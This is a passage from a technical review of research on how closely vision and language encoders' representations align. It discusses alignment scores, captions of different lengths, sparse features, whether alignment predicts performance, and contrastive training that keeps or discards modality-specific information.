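The last row assumes that the text encoder represents the added features as strongly as the others. If it does, longer captions should close much of a gap caused by missing information and leave a gap caused by different organisation unchanged.

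### Longer captions for the same photographs

Koepke and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 labelled classes. A Gemini model described each photograph at seven lengths, with instructions to report only what was visible. The shortest description was one sentence of under 15 words, and the longest was meant to have at least 1,000 words. They measured alignment between DINOv2 and 12 language models, using the best-matching layers and calibrating every score against shuffled captions.

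The comparison is with same-modality ceilings, the scores two good encoders reach when given the same photographs or the same captions. RSA was about 0.95 between vision models from one family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Language models from different families also represented the relations among captions within a class very similarly, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

Longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, as noted earlier, which left image–text alignment below the vision ceiling by an amount that depended on the score:

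| Score | Image–text alignment as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from differences in how the encoders organise information. They argue that richer captions would close the gap if missing descriptions caused it. The high ceilings also show that encoders of each modality represent fine differences consistently, so the gap is not just random error.

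Richer captions closed part of the gap. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 as the generated captions became longer. Missing information therefore explains some of the low alignment with short captions, but the cause of the rest is disputed.

The percentages also depend on which models set the ceiling. An RSA of 0.55 is 58% of a ceiling of 0.95 but 67% of a ceiling of 0.82. Some vision models would set a far lower ceiling. In a pilot test, Kutlu found that masked autoencoders scored only about 0.05 to 0.09 with other image encoders. All these encoders received the same photographs, so differences in training alone can evidently produce very low alignment, either because encoders arrange the same content differently or because they keep different parts of it.

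### Agreement in three components

To find out why CKA and RSA differ so much, Koepke and colleagues split each representation into principal components, the directions along which the items vary, ordered from most to least variance. They used 5,000 photographs with 500-word captions and kept only the leading components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

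Those three components account for only 27% and 31% of the variance in the two representations but 80% of the weight in CKA. CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. If both components in a match have a tenth of the largest variance, the match counts for a hundredth as much as one between the largest components. Adding the minor components lowered CKA by just 0.01. RSA ranks distances, many of which are nearly equal, so minor components can decide which of two distances is larger.

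The pattern was similar for all 12 language models. Alignment peaked at three components in 23 of 24 tests, which covered both individual photographs and class averages. It then fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual photographs and by 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the minor components are not noise. Adding them lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models, so models of the same modality must arrange them similarly. This is much better evidence than their other finding, that adding the components brings each representation closer to its own full version. That would happen even if the components were pure noise, because the full version includes them.

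Missing information could produce the same result. Two vision models can represent the lighting in a photograph similarly, and two language models the phrasing of a caption, though neither kind of content appears in the other modality. If the minor components encode such content, they would match within each modality but not across modalities. The fall in RSA shows that they don't match across modalities, but not whether they hold different content or the same content arranged differently.

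### What the ceilings and captions leave open

Kutlu raises a related objection to same-modality ceilings. When two language models read the same caption, its wording and emphasis appear in both representations and raise their alignment. An image shares no wording with its caption, so Kutlu gives the two language models different captions of the same scene.

Kutlu also compared DINOv2's best alignment with a vision model from another family to its average alignment with three large language models, after correcting the language-model average for differences between captions. The gap in CKA was 0.058 on COCO photographs, with an interval of 0.045 to 0.072. Kutlu had required the whole interval to exceed 0.05 before calling the gap genuine, so this result was inconclusive. Even a corrected gap may partly reflect missing information, because two vision models given the same photograph share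 details that the captions omit.

The within-class comparison was meant to show where the disagreement lies. Koepke and colleagues' percentages don't fit well with their claim that the gap is largest for the finest structure. Relative to the vision ceiling, alignment within classes is about as high as alignment between class averages, and both are much higher than alignment over all photographs. If captions omitted most of what distinguishes one goldfish photograph from another, within-class alignment should be far below its ceiling.

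Overall RSA is low mostly because of pairs from different classes. With 15 photographs per class, fewer than 0.1% of all pairs are from the same class, so the score depends almost entirely on comparisons such as whether a particular goldfish is closer to a particular lemon or a particular shark. Averaging within each class removes much of what is specific to one photograph or caption, and He and colleagues found that this raises alignment. The mismatch may therefore involve features such as background and colour, which vary within a class and also affect distances to other classes.

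The plateau with longer captions is also weaker evidence against missing information than it first appears. Even a 1,000-word description leaves out many textures, exact shapes and positions. The same Gemini model wrote every version, so the longer ones may add detail about objects already mentioned and still omit what the model tends to leave out.

Averaging may hide some details that the longer captions include. Koepke and colleagues represent a photograph by its class token but a caption by the average over its tokens. Suppose a lighting feature appears only in the tokens of one 10-word phrase in a 500-word caption. Those tokens make up about 2% of the average, so the feature has only 0.04% of the variance it would have if every token carried it. Language models can spread information from one token to later ones, so the real loss is probably smaller. The high language ceiling does not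 rule out this loss, because averaging affects both language models in the same way.

A similarity score may not use every detail that a representation contains. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examines this problem in jointly trained image–text encoders, which often fail to match a photograph to the caption with the correct left–right relation. Their usual similarity score gave an accuracy of 0.502, no better than guessing. By the study's calculation, the best direction in the same representations would give 0.935. Testing whether specific details can be predicted from each encoder's representation would similarly help distinguish absent content from content that the alignment score misses.

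### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model of how encoders can represent the same content in different ways. They write an encoder's representation of an item X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that shows which attributes the item has, such as being red or round. It is the signal, which all encoders share. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the encoder's space. M and A are biases that depend on the encoder and its training, and η is noise left by imperfect learning.

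If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two items is roughly the sum, over the attributes they share, of the product of their strengths. Suppose an apple is red, round and a fruit, a ball is red, round and a toy, and a banana is yellow, long and a fruit. An image encoder gives colours and shapes a strength of 2 and kinds of object a strength of 1, while a text encoder does the opposite:

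| Pair | Shared attributes | Similarity in the image encoder | Similarity in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and ball | red, round | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Apple and banana | fruit | 1 | 4 |

The encoders agree on every attribute but disagree about the apple's nearest neighbour.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that when bias and noise are small, items that share enough attributes are similar in every encoder. They offer this to explain why neighbours align better than overall distances do. The guarantee weakens when attribute strengths vary a lot, as in the example. In the features they extracted from real encoders, the 95th percentile of strength was often 5 to 18 times the 5th percentile. Similarity multiplies a shared attribute's strengths in the two items, so one strong shared attribute can outweigh 25 or more weak ones.

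To extract these features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of 16,384, on 30 representations of COCO photographs and captions. Mutual kNN with k = 10, measured on samples of 1,000 items, was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original representations, especially across modalities. Alignment improved greatly for the masked autoencoders, whose original representations align poorly with those of other encoders.

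Each sparse autoencoder was trained on one encoder's representations without using the pairs, and its features cannot contain information that those representations lacked. The higher alignment must therefore come from rearranging content or discarding some of it. This suggests that differences in organisation explain part of the gap, although discarding content unique to one modality would also raise alignment.

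With k = 100, the sparse features aligned less well than the original representations. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to encoders converging only on local neighbourhoods, but they also removed every feature active on more than 10% of items, which could be another reason. Broad features, such as one for indoor scenes, may determine which 100 of the 1,000 items are nearest.

Their model gives a photograph and its caption the same attributes, so it assumes that neither lacks information the other has. In the experiments, however, they allowed 128 active features per item for image models and 32 for text models, because photographs contain more information than one-sentence captions. They also acknowledge that a sparse feature can mix several meanings and that the features are not the only correct set of units.

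A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of bias. Subtracting each encoder's average representation and rescaling the results to length 1 raised alignment for nearly all pairs of models and scores. Subtracting a constant loses no information about the items, so missing information cannot explain this improvement.

Noise could lower alignment even between encoders that receive the same content and would organise it the same way without noise. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on single English words. Language models and text-embedding models aligned better on common words than on rare ones, and the drop in alignment was roughly proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, as expected from sampling error. The trend held when they used only nouns or only single-token words. Image–text alignment may be lower for rare subjects for the same reason, but a test on words alone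 cannot show this.

### Finding a matching subspace

In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) used pairs of texts and three-dimensional shapes to search for matching directions in their representations. They trained three encoders on shapes alone and compared them with text encoders. The highest CKA was 0.12, between the 3D encoder PointBERT and CLIP's text encoder, which had also learned from images. PointBERT scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, which had learned only from text.

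They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in each representation whose values correlate most strongly across the pairs. They fitted it on 30,000 shape–caption pairs, kept 50 directions from each side, and learned a linear map between them. For PointBERT, the table compares this with a linear map between the full representations, tested on 500 other shapes. Matching means assigning all 500 captions to shapes, and top-5 retrieval means ranking the correct shape among the first five for a caption:

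| Text encoder | Matching, full | Matching, 50 directions | Top-5 retrieval, full | Top-5 retrieval, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.8% | 30.8% | 23.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa | 7.8% | 23.2% | 15.6% | 28.4% |
| BERT | 6.4% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 18.2% |

Matching improved for all nine combinations of 3D and text encoders, but top-5 retrieval fell slightly for two of them. Gains were larger with a second method, based on CKA, where top-5 retrieval for PointBERT and CLIP rose from 15% to 60%. That comparison is less even, because the CKA-based method alone used 1,000 pairs, while finding the subspace took 30,000.

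The test on new shapes matters because CCA can find correlations by chance. With 1,000 pairs, it would find perfectly correlated directions in any two unrelated representations with 512 numbers each. Success on new shapes shows that the two encoders share some information, despite their very low CKA.

The inputs share much more information than this method recovered. OpenShape, a 3D encoder trained to match CLIP, ranked the correct shape in the top five for 94% of captions, so terse captions cannot explain most of the gap. Separately trained encoders may discard some of the shared content or store it in a form that a linear map cannot match.

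The subspace also changes which items are most similar. For a sheep, the full 3D representation tended to retrieve objects with a similar shape, while the subspace retrieved other animals. Distances between captions matched the geometry of the shapes more closely in the text subspace than in the full text representation. Each encoder therefore contains some of the information that the other emphasises, but gives it less weight.

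The subspace still does not cleanly separate shared information from unique information. CCA finds only linear relations, and 30,000 pairs may be too few to detect weak ones. The best number of directions also varied, with one 3D encoder doing better with 200 than with 50, so this number does not measure how much information the modalities share. CCA ignores how much variance a direction has, so a strong correlation does not mean that the shared content accounts for much of the variance in either encoder's representations.

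Hadgi and colleagues suggest using the method to study why images and text align imperfectly. One could apply it to the minor components where Koepke and colleagues found disagreement. If CCA found directions there that also matched on new pairs, those components would contain shared content in a different arrangement. If it found none, the content could be missing from one modality or related nonlinearly.

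## Does closer alignment go with better performance?

If good models converge on one representation, an encoder's alignment with a good model should indicate how good the encoder is. In this Anna Karenina scenario, strong encoders should resemble one another, though weak ones can each fail in a different way. Such a relation would be useful because alignment can be computed from paired data alone, without the labels needed to measure accuracy.

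The 2024 finding that better language models align more closely with vision models fits this expectation, although Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off among newer models. But two encoders that record only whether a scene is indoors would align perfectly and be useless for naming fruit. An encoder may also become less aligned as it improves, if it learns something the other modality lacks. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested how closely alignment follows performance in synthetic data, altered Wikipedia captions and real multimodal datasets.

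### Synthetic labels

For each depth of φ and each random seed in the synthetic task, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues correlated the accuracy of the second modality's ten encoders with their alignment to the first modality's encoder. When the label depended only on shared features, the correlations were strong and varied little. As U rose, their median fell towards zero and their spread widened. Above U = 3, some correlations were negative, even though deeper encoders remained more accurate.

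The table gives the correlation between alignment and accuracy for three depths of φ:

| U | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| 6 layers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 9 layers | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

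The decline is uneven, and the negative values may be due to chance, since a correlation for one φ and one seed is computed from only ten encoders. If alignment and accuracy were unrelated, such correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so many would be negative. The results show that alignment stops predicting accuracy at high U, but not that more accurate encoders are generally less aligned.

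A simple case shows why the relation weakens. Suppose the label is the sum of eight bits, of which four are shared and two are unique to each input, so U = 4. The encoder of X₁ is perfect, and the encoder of X₂ learns its six relevant bits in stages:

| Bits learned from X₂ | Share of the label's variance explained | CKA with the perfect encoder of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shared | 25% | 0.33 |
| 4 shared | 50% | 0.67 |
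| 4 shared and 2 unique | 75% | 0.44 |

Learning information that the modalities share improves both an encoder's performance and its alignment, while learning information unique to its own modality improves performance further but lowers alignment. Across encoders that differ in how much of each kind they learn, performance and alignment can therefore have almost any correlation.

Heterogeneity follows a similar pattern. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues compared ten-layer encoders across different depths of φ. At low U, a shallower φ gave both higher accuracy and higher alignment. Above U = 4, it still gave higher accuracy, but not reliably higher alignment.

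### Altered Wikipedia captions

For the Wikipedia pairs, performance again means a language model's bits per byte of text. In a preprint, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues deleted characters from the captions and added noise to the images. With 5% of each altered, better language models aligned more closely with DINOv2. At 25%, some less aligned models outperformed more aligned ones, and by 45% the correlation between performance and alignment had largely vanished.

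This is weak evidence about unique information. The ranking of the language models changed with the amount of damage, and small BLOOM models ranked best at 25% and 45%. A ranking based on undamaged text would not have changed, so the researchers must have measured performance on the damaged captions. Predicting text with missing letters is a poor test of a language model's general quality.

The published version of the study uses a better test. GPT-4o rewrote each caption in ten steps, changing 10% to 100% of its meaning, while the image stayed the same. In the example from the prompt, a golden sunset first turns crimson and violet and later becomes a sunrise. The table gives the results for DINOv2, with the correlations averaged over its four sizes:

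| Meaning changed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The slope is the rise in mutual kNN for an improvement of 1 bit per byte, so a language model that is better by 0.25 bits per byte scores about 0.028 higher at 10% but only 0.006 higher at 90%. The correlation is much more stable. At 90%, it was still between 0.50 and 0.69 for four of the five families of vision models, but only 0.13 for masked autoencoders.

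Tjandrasuwita and colleagues emphasise the falling slope and conclude that language models can improve without becoming more aligned. But the slope would fall even if better models kept their relative advantage. For example, if rewriting the captions halves every model's alignment above chance, it also halves the slope but leaves the models' ranking unchanged. The rewritten captions also contradict the photograph instead of adding to what it shows, so the experiment mostly tests mismatched pairs.

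### Sentiment, humour and spoken digits

The third test uses five datasets from MultiBench, a collection of multimodal benchmarks. MOSEI and MOSI contain videos labelled for sentiment, UR-FUNNY covers humour in TED talks, and MUStARD covers sarcasm in television shows. AVMNIST pairs handwritten digits with recordings of the same digits read aloud.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained 30 transformers on each modality separately, using ten depths and three random seeds per depth. To compare text with vision, for example, they chose the vision model with the best validation score and measured every text model's alignment with it. They then correlated these 30 alignment scores with the text models' performance. Swapping the roles of text and vision gives a second correlation for the same pair.

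On the digits, the correlation was 0.89 for image models and 0.72 for audio models. The preprint had given 0.94 and 0.97. The published version uses rank correlations in several places where the preprint used Pearson correlations, which may explain part of the difference. The other datasets gave much weaker and often negative values, as this selection shows:

| Dataset | Vision models, aligned with text | Text models, aligned with vision | Audio models, aligned with text | Text models, aligned with audio |
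|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | −0.09 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| MOSI | 0.12 | −0.41 | 0.40 | −0.39 |
| UR-FUNNY | −0.23 | 0.28 | −0.37 | 0.08 |
| MUStARD | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With 30 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. These four datasets have 24 correlations, including the vision–audio comparisons. Nine pass this threshold, five negative and four positive.

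The clearest pattern is that better text models for MOSEI and MOSI were less aligned with both vision and audio. This makes sense if sentiment depends largely on what the speaker says. Liang and colleagues' estimates for MOSEI fit this explanation, but their human ratings, in which redundancy scored highest, do not. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues nevertheless cite the ratings as evidence that most of these datasets contain much unique information.

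All six correlations on MUStARD are positive, which complicates the pattern. Fang and colleagues estimate that its video and text hold little unique information about the label and mostly synergy, which is information available only from both together. An encoder that receives one modality cannot use synergy, so most of what it can learn would be redundant, and we would expect a positive correlation. The dataset is also small, with 414 clips for training and 138 for testing. For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error on 138 clips is about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points on MOSEI's 4,643 test clips. Differences between the MUStARD models may be mostly noise.

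The high correlation on digits could arise from the label alone. Suppose an image classifier is always right, while an audio classifier is right with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine digits. The CKA between their predicted classes, each coded as a list of nine zeros and a one, is

CKA = ((10p − 1) / 9)²

This is 0.44 at 70% accuracy and 0.79 at 90%, so alignment rises with accuracy even if the classifiers share only the digit. For a balanced yes/no label, two classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 60% and independent errors have a CKA of only (0.6 × 0.2)² = 0.014. Alignment between weak classifiers therefore depends mostly on what else they represent.

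Digits are probably easier to classify than sarcasm or humour, so difficulty could explain part of the contrast between the datasets. To preserve redundancy, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues left out the noise that researchers usually add to AVMNIST, which also made the task easier.

None of these correlations shows that alignment causes good performance. The models for each modality differ only in depth and random seed (apart from any differences in tuning), and depth may affect both alignment and performance. Deeper models also have more layers in which to find a good match. All 30 alignment scores depend on a single reference model, so a different reference model could change the correlation.

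### Equal performance with different internal structure

Even a strong correlation would not mean that good performance requires a particular representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so a single image shows its output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the parents of the next generation. The researchers then took a network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull.

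The two skulls look identical, but the networks that produce them are very different inside, as Kumar and colleagues found by displaying the activity of each hidden unit as an image. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing certain single weights makes the skull wink or changes the height of its mouth. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. The difference persisted when the researchers examined principal components and random directions in weight space, so a rotation of the hidden space does not seem to explain it.

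This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that networks with the same outputs must have the same structure, but it is only weak evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Drawing one picture is a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge when they have to solve many tasks. The networks also came from different search methods, so the comparison does not show that two networks trained with SGD would differ as much. Kumar and colleagues say only that large models might have the same problem.

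*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks, whose weights can change continuously while the error stays at its minimum. As the weights change, so can the hidden representations, their sensitivity to noise, and what a linear decoder can read from them. Two encoders can therefore perform equally well on their training task but differ in how useful they are for another.

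Networks can also appear interchangeable while using different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* using model stitching. They trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale digits. They then connected the first network's lower layers to the second's upper layers through a joining layer, and trained only that layer to match each colour to a digit class. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits, although the patches contained no shapes.

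The same method worked across modalities. A network trained on photographs, joined just before the final layer to one trained on birdsong, classified ten kinds of photographs with 88% accuracy. The birdsong network was 78% accurate on its own task. Even clusters of random numbers could replace the lower layers of an ImageNet classifier. Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering, because if a representation separates the classes well, the joining layer only has to map each cluster to the right place. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters.

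They did not test CKA or mutual kNN, and stitching is more flexible than either because it learns from labels. But clustering can raise these scores too. Suppose every digit has its own background colour, and one encoder uses only the colour while the other uses only the shape. If both put the ten classes in tight, equally spaced clusters, their CKA is close to 1. With 100 items per class and unrelated arrangements within each class, mutual kNN at k = 10 is about 0.10, ten times the chance level. Both encoders are accurate and well aligned on the original images, but the colour encoder fails if the background colours change, and alignment measured on the original images would not reveal this.

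### When alignment indicates quality

Evidence from video suggests that the link between alignment and performance depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues tested video encoders that had learned without text, keeping the encoders fixed and training a separate decoder for each task. Encoders that aligned better with text were generally better at recognising actions on two datasets, Kinetics and SSv2. Alignment correlated only weakly with performance on point tracking, which requires following individual points from frame to frame. Captions often name an action but rarely give exact positions, so an encoder can improve at tracking without becoming more similar to a text encoder.

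Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. They used 1,024 pairs of film posters and plot summaries from MM-IMDb and the same pretrained vision and language models as in the Wikipedia test. For each genre, they predicted whether a film belonged to it from the language models' representations, then fitted a line relating performance to alignment. The alignment scores were the same for every genre, but the slope of the line varied. Among the ten genres they examined most closely, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.14 and was negative for one. The same alignment scores can therefore be a useful guide to performance on some tasks and misleading on others.

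Alignment also depends on the training objective. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) compares 24 text models with 14 vision models. Some of the text models had learned to give similar representations to different versions of the same text, such as a sentence and its translation into another language and back. The better a text model did on this objective, the more closely it aligned with vision models. Models trained this way also aligned better than next-token models, some of which were much larger. A small sentence encoder can therefore align more closely with vision models than a large language model that can do far more.

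Alignment is most informative when the encoders being compared have similar training, the reference model is strong, and the task depends on content both modalities contain. Even then, a high alignment score can come from a shortcut that both modalities support. When it is unclear whether the task depends on shared content, testing the encoders on a small labelled sample can show whether the better ones are more aligned.

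## What is gained and lost when encoders are trained to align?

Researchers can test whether alignment itself improves an encoder by adding a loss that rewards alignment and measuring the change in performance. Such losses are also common in applications like image search.

### What a contrastive loss rewards

Suppose a batch contains N photographs and their captions, and zᵢ and wᵢ are the representations of the i-th photograph and caption, scaled to length 1. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, is the average of two parts. The part that matches photographs to captions is

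L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(zᵢ·wᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·wⱼ/t)]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption from all N, and the other part does the same for the right photograph. A lower temperature t turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. On average, log N − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two representations, so reducing the loss L raises this bound.

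Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, calculate how much mutual information is available. Let X₁ = [r, u₁] and X₂ = [r, u₂], where r is the shared part and all three parts are independent. Then

I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁,X₂)
= [H(r) + H(u₁)] + [H(r) + H(u₂)] − [H(r) + H(u₁) + H(u₂)] = H(r)

The unique parts cancel, so encoders that keep only r already reach the maximum. (Independence between each pair of parts, which is all that Choi and Kwak's definition requires, is not enough. If u₂ is 1 exactly when the fair bits r and u₁ differ, any two parts are independent, but X₁ determines X₂ and the inputs have 2 bits in common.)

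Choi and Kwak infer that contrastive representations contain only shared content. This goes too far, because encoders that keep everything reach the same maximum. A penalty β on the total information each encoder keeps would break the tie:

J = I(Z₁;Z₂) − β[I(Z₁;X₁) + I(Z₂;X₂)]

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the representations. If r, u₁ and u₂ are fair bits, J has these values:

| Each encoder keeps | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
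|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The shared bit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The unique bit | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the objective does not reward unique content, but it does not remove it either.

The temperature has a similar effect in the actual loss. Suppose half of the squared length of each encoder's embeddings comes from unique features, in directions that the other encoder does not use. These features add nothing to the similarity of a photograph and a caption, so the similarity falls by half, and halving the temperature t restores the original loss exactly. Yet if the encoders have as many unique features as shared ones, all equally strong, their CKA falls from 1 to 0.5. An encoder pair with an adjustable temperature can therefore keep much unique content without increasing the loss.

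*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* confirms experimentally that unique content can survive alignment training. One encoder received computer-generated images, and the other received a list of the factors that produced them, such as shape, size and colour. One factor was left off the list. After the encoders were trained with InfoNCE, a linear classifier tried to recover that factor from the image representation. Object colour remained largely recoverable, with the classifier removing 54% and 69% of the uncertainty about it in two datasets. For shape, the figure was 77% in one dataset but only about 10% in two others. Image encoders kept less of the missing factor when they were deeper or trained at a higher fixed temperature. Those that kept more of it tended to have lower CKA with the other encoder.

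### Varying the strength of alignment

Fang and colleagues trained two encoders to predict the same label, each from its own modality, and added a contrastive loss with an adjustable weight λ:

total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss

At λ = 0 the encoders train independently. In the synthetic task, the researchers raised λ in steps to 2 and varied how many of the eight label-determining bits the inputs share. CKA, SVCCA and mutual kNN rose with λ in every case, but accuracy did not:

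| Relevant bits shared | Accuracy as λ rises | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 6 | Rises, then levels off | Any value on the plateau |
| 4 | Rises, then falls | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 or 0 | Falls steadily | 0 |

The design of the data explains this pattern. The alignment loss rewards both encoders for representing the eight bits their inputs share, whether or not those bits affect the label. If all eight do, the loss trains the encoders to represent exactly the right features, without the randomness of the labels. If none does, it favors irrelevant features and weakens the four unique bits each encoder needs. This probably happens because a strong unique feature makes matched pairs less similar, so training shrinks it. Limited capacity is a less likely cause, since the encoders have room for every input bit.

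Fang and colleagues then tested three real datasets with λ between 0 and 4. The table gives their estimates, in bits, of the redundancy in each pair of modalities and of the information unique to the encoder's own modality:

| Encoder (other modality) | Redundancy | Unique | Accuracy as λ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI video (text) | 0.123 | 0.001 | Generally rises, then levels off |
| MOSEI text (video) | 0.123 | 0.163 | Peaks near λ = 0.75, then drops slightly |
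| AVMNIST audio (image) | 0.17 | 0.03 | Rises slightly to a peak |
| AVMNIST image (audio) | 0.17 | 0.97 | Falls slightly, then partly recovers |
| MUStARD video (audio) | 0.14 | 0.02 | Rises from 54% to 62% |
| MUStARD audio (video) | 0.14 | 0.01 | Rises from 58% to 66% |

These results fit the synthetic pattern but are weaker evidence for it. Fang and colleagues use the digit images as their real-data example of unique information, yet their appendix describes the dataset as highly redundant. As with Liang and colleagues' estimates for digits, the high figure probably reflects weak audio features. On MUStARD, a gain of 8 percentage points is 11 of the 138 test clips, and picking the best of nine λ values makes some gain likely by chance. Any real gain probably comes from the small amount of redundancy, since a single encoder cannot use the synergy that dominates this dataset.

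### The redundancy bound

Shihata (2026), in *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning*, analyses the objective J for β between 0 and 0.5. The analysis applies partial information decomposition to what the two representations reveal about the state of the world, W. It assumes that the inputs are independent once W is known, so that everything they have in common comes from W. Then

I(Z₁;Z₂) = I(W;Z₁) + I(W;Z₂) − I(W;Z₁,Z₂) = R − S

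Each encoder's total information is I(Zᵢ;Xᵢ) = R + Uᵢ + Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is noise unrelated to W. Substituting both into J gives

J = (1 − 2β)R − S − β(U₁ + U₂) − β(N₁ + N₂)

Only redundancy has a positive weight, but the penalty on unique information comes entirely from the β term, which ordinary contrastive training lacks. At β = 0, the formula reduces to R − S.

The redundancy bound requires a stronger condition, that the two representations are exactly equal or that each contains nothing beyond what the other input provides. The representations then contain at most as much information about W as the redundancy of the original inputs, and lose at least the inputs' unique information and synergy. For example, if W consists of the fair bits r, u₁ and u₂, equal representations of [r, u₁] and [r, u₂] can contain only r, 1 of the 3 bits. The bound is also 1 bit under Bertschinger and colleagues'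 measure of redundancy, but 2 bits under Williams and Beer's, so how tight it is depends on the measure.

Requiring representations to be exactly equal can discard information that the modalities share. Suppose two sensors report the same fair bit, each with an independent 1% chance of error. Their readings share 0.86 bits of information, but representations of them that always agree would have to be constant, and so would carry no information. The bound describes the limit of perfect agreement, which ordinary training does not reach.

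In Shihata's synthetic experiment, much of the unique information survived short of that limit. Alignment-only training raised CKA to 0.914, but a linear regression could still recover the features private to each modality with an R² of 0.79, down from about 0.95 before this training. This is less surprising given the CKA formula for shared and unique features. With equal numbers of each, CKA is 0.914 when the unique features still have about 31% of the shared features' variance.

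### Separating shared and private parts

Shihata's D-JEPA splits each representation into a shared part and a private part to protect unique content. The alignment loss acts only on the shared parts. Within each modality, the shared and private parts together have to predict features of hidden portions of that modality's input, and a penalty discourages correlation between them. The two modalities' private parts can still be related, so a later model can combine them to use synergy.

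The table compares methods on synthetic data and on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. It gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on both representations together:

| Training | Shared label | Label private to modality 1 | Synergistic label | CLEVR answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the frozen features | 84.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% | 45.57% |
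| Alignment alone | 81.1% | 55.3% | 48.3% | 21.25% |
| Alignment and prediction, no split | 81.3% | 69.5% | 49.7% | 27.96% |
| D-JEPA | 79.4% | 74.9% | 84.2% | 39.61% |

On the synthetic data, the split restored nearly all the accuracy on the synergistic label, which had fallen to chance, and most of the accuracy on the private label. As intended, the private features were much easier to recover from the private part (R² = 0.88) than from the shared part (R² = 0.25).

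The CLEVR result is harder to interpret. D-JEPA beat alignment alone by 18 percentage points but remained below the frozen DINOv2 and BERT features it started from. From the question alone, those features reached 42.02% and D-JEPA reached 39.07%. Adding the image raised D-JEPA's score by only about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Its improvement over alignment alone therefore comes mostly from preserving information about the question. Alignment alone reduced the R² for predicting the question's type from 0.963 to 0.159, while D-JEPA kept it at 0.713.

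Shihata does not present CLEVR as a test of the bound, because alignment failed there. The aligned encoders' CKA was only 0.016, compared with 0.004 for shuffled pairs. A question such as how many cubes are behind a cylinder contains little information about the scene, so the loss damaged the representations without aligning them. D-JEPA's shared parts were no more aligned than chance either. The split alone did not help on CLEVR, where D-JEPA without the correlation penalty scored 27.99%, about the same as the unsplit version with prediction.

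### Compressing, fusing or adapting

D-JEPA sets unique content aside, whereas the information-bottleneck method in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* is designed to remove it. The method adds β times the squared distance between paired representations to the contrastive loss. In the experiments with images and factors, a higher β increased CKA and removed more unique content, but also removed some shared content and lowered accuracy. When the temperature was trainable, it fell as β rose, and the encoders kept more unique content than at a fixed temperature. This would be expected if keeping such content raises the loss less at a lower temperature.

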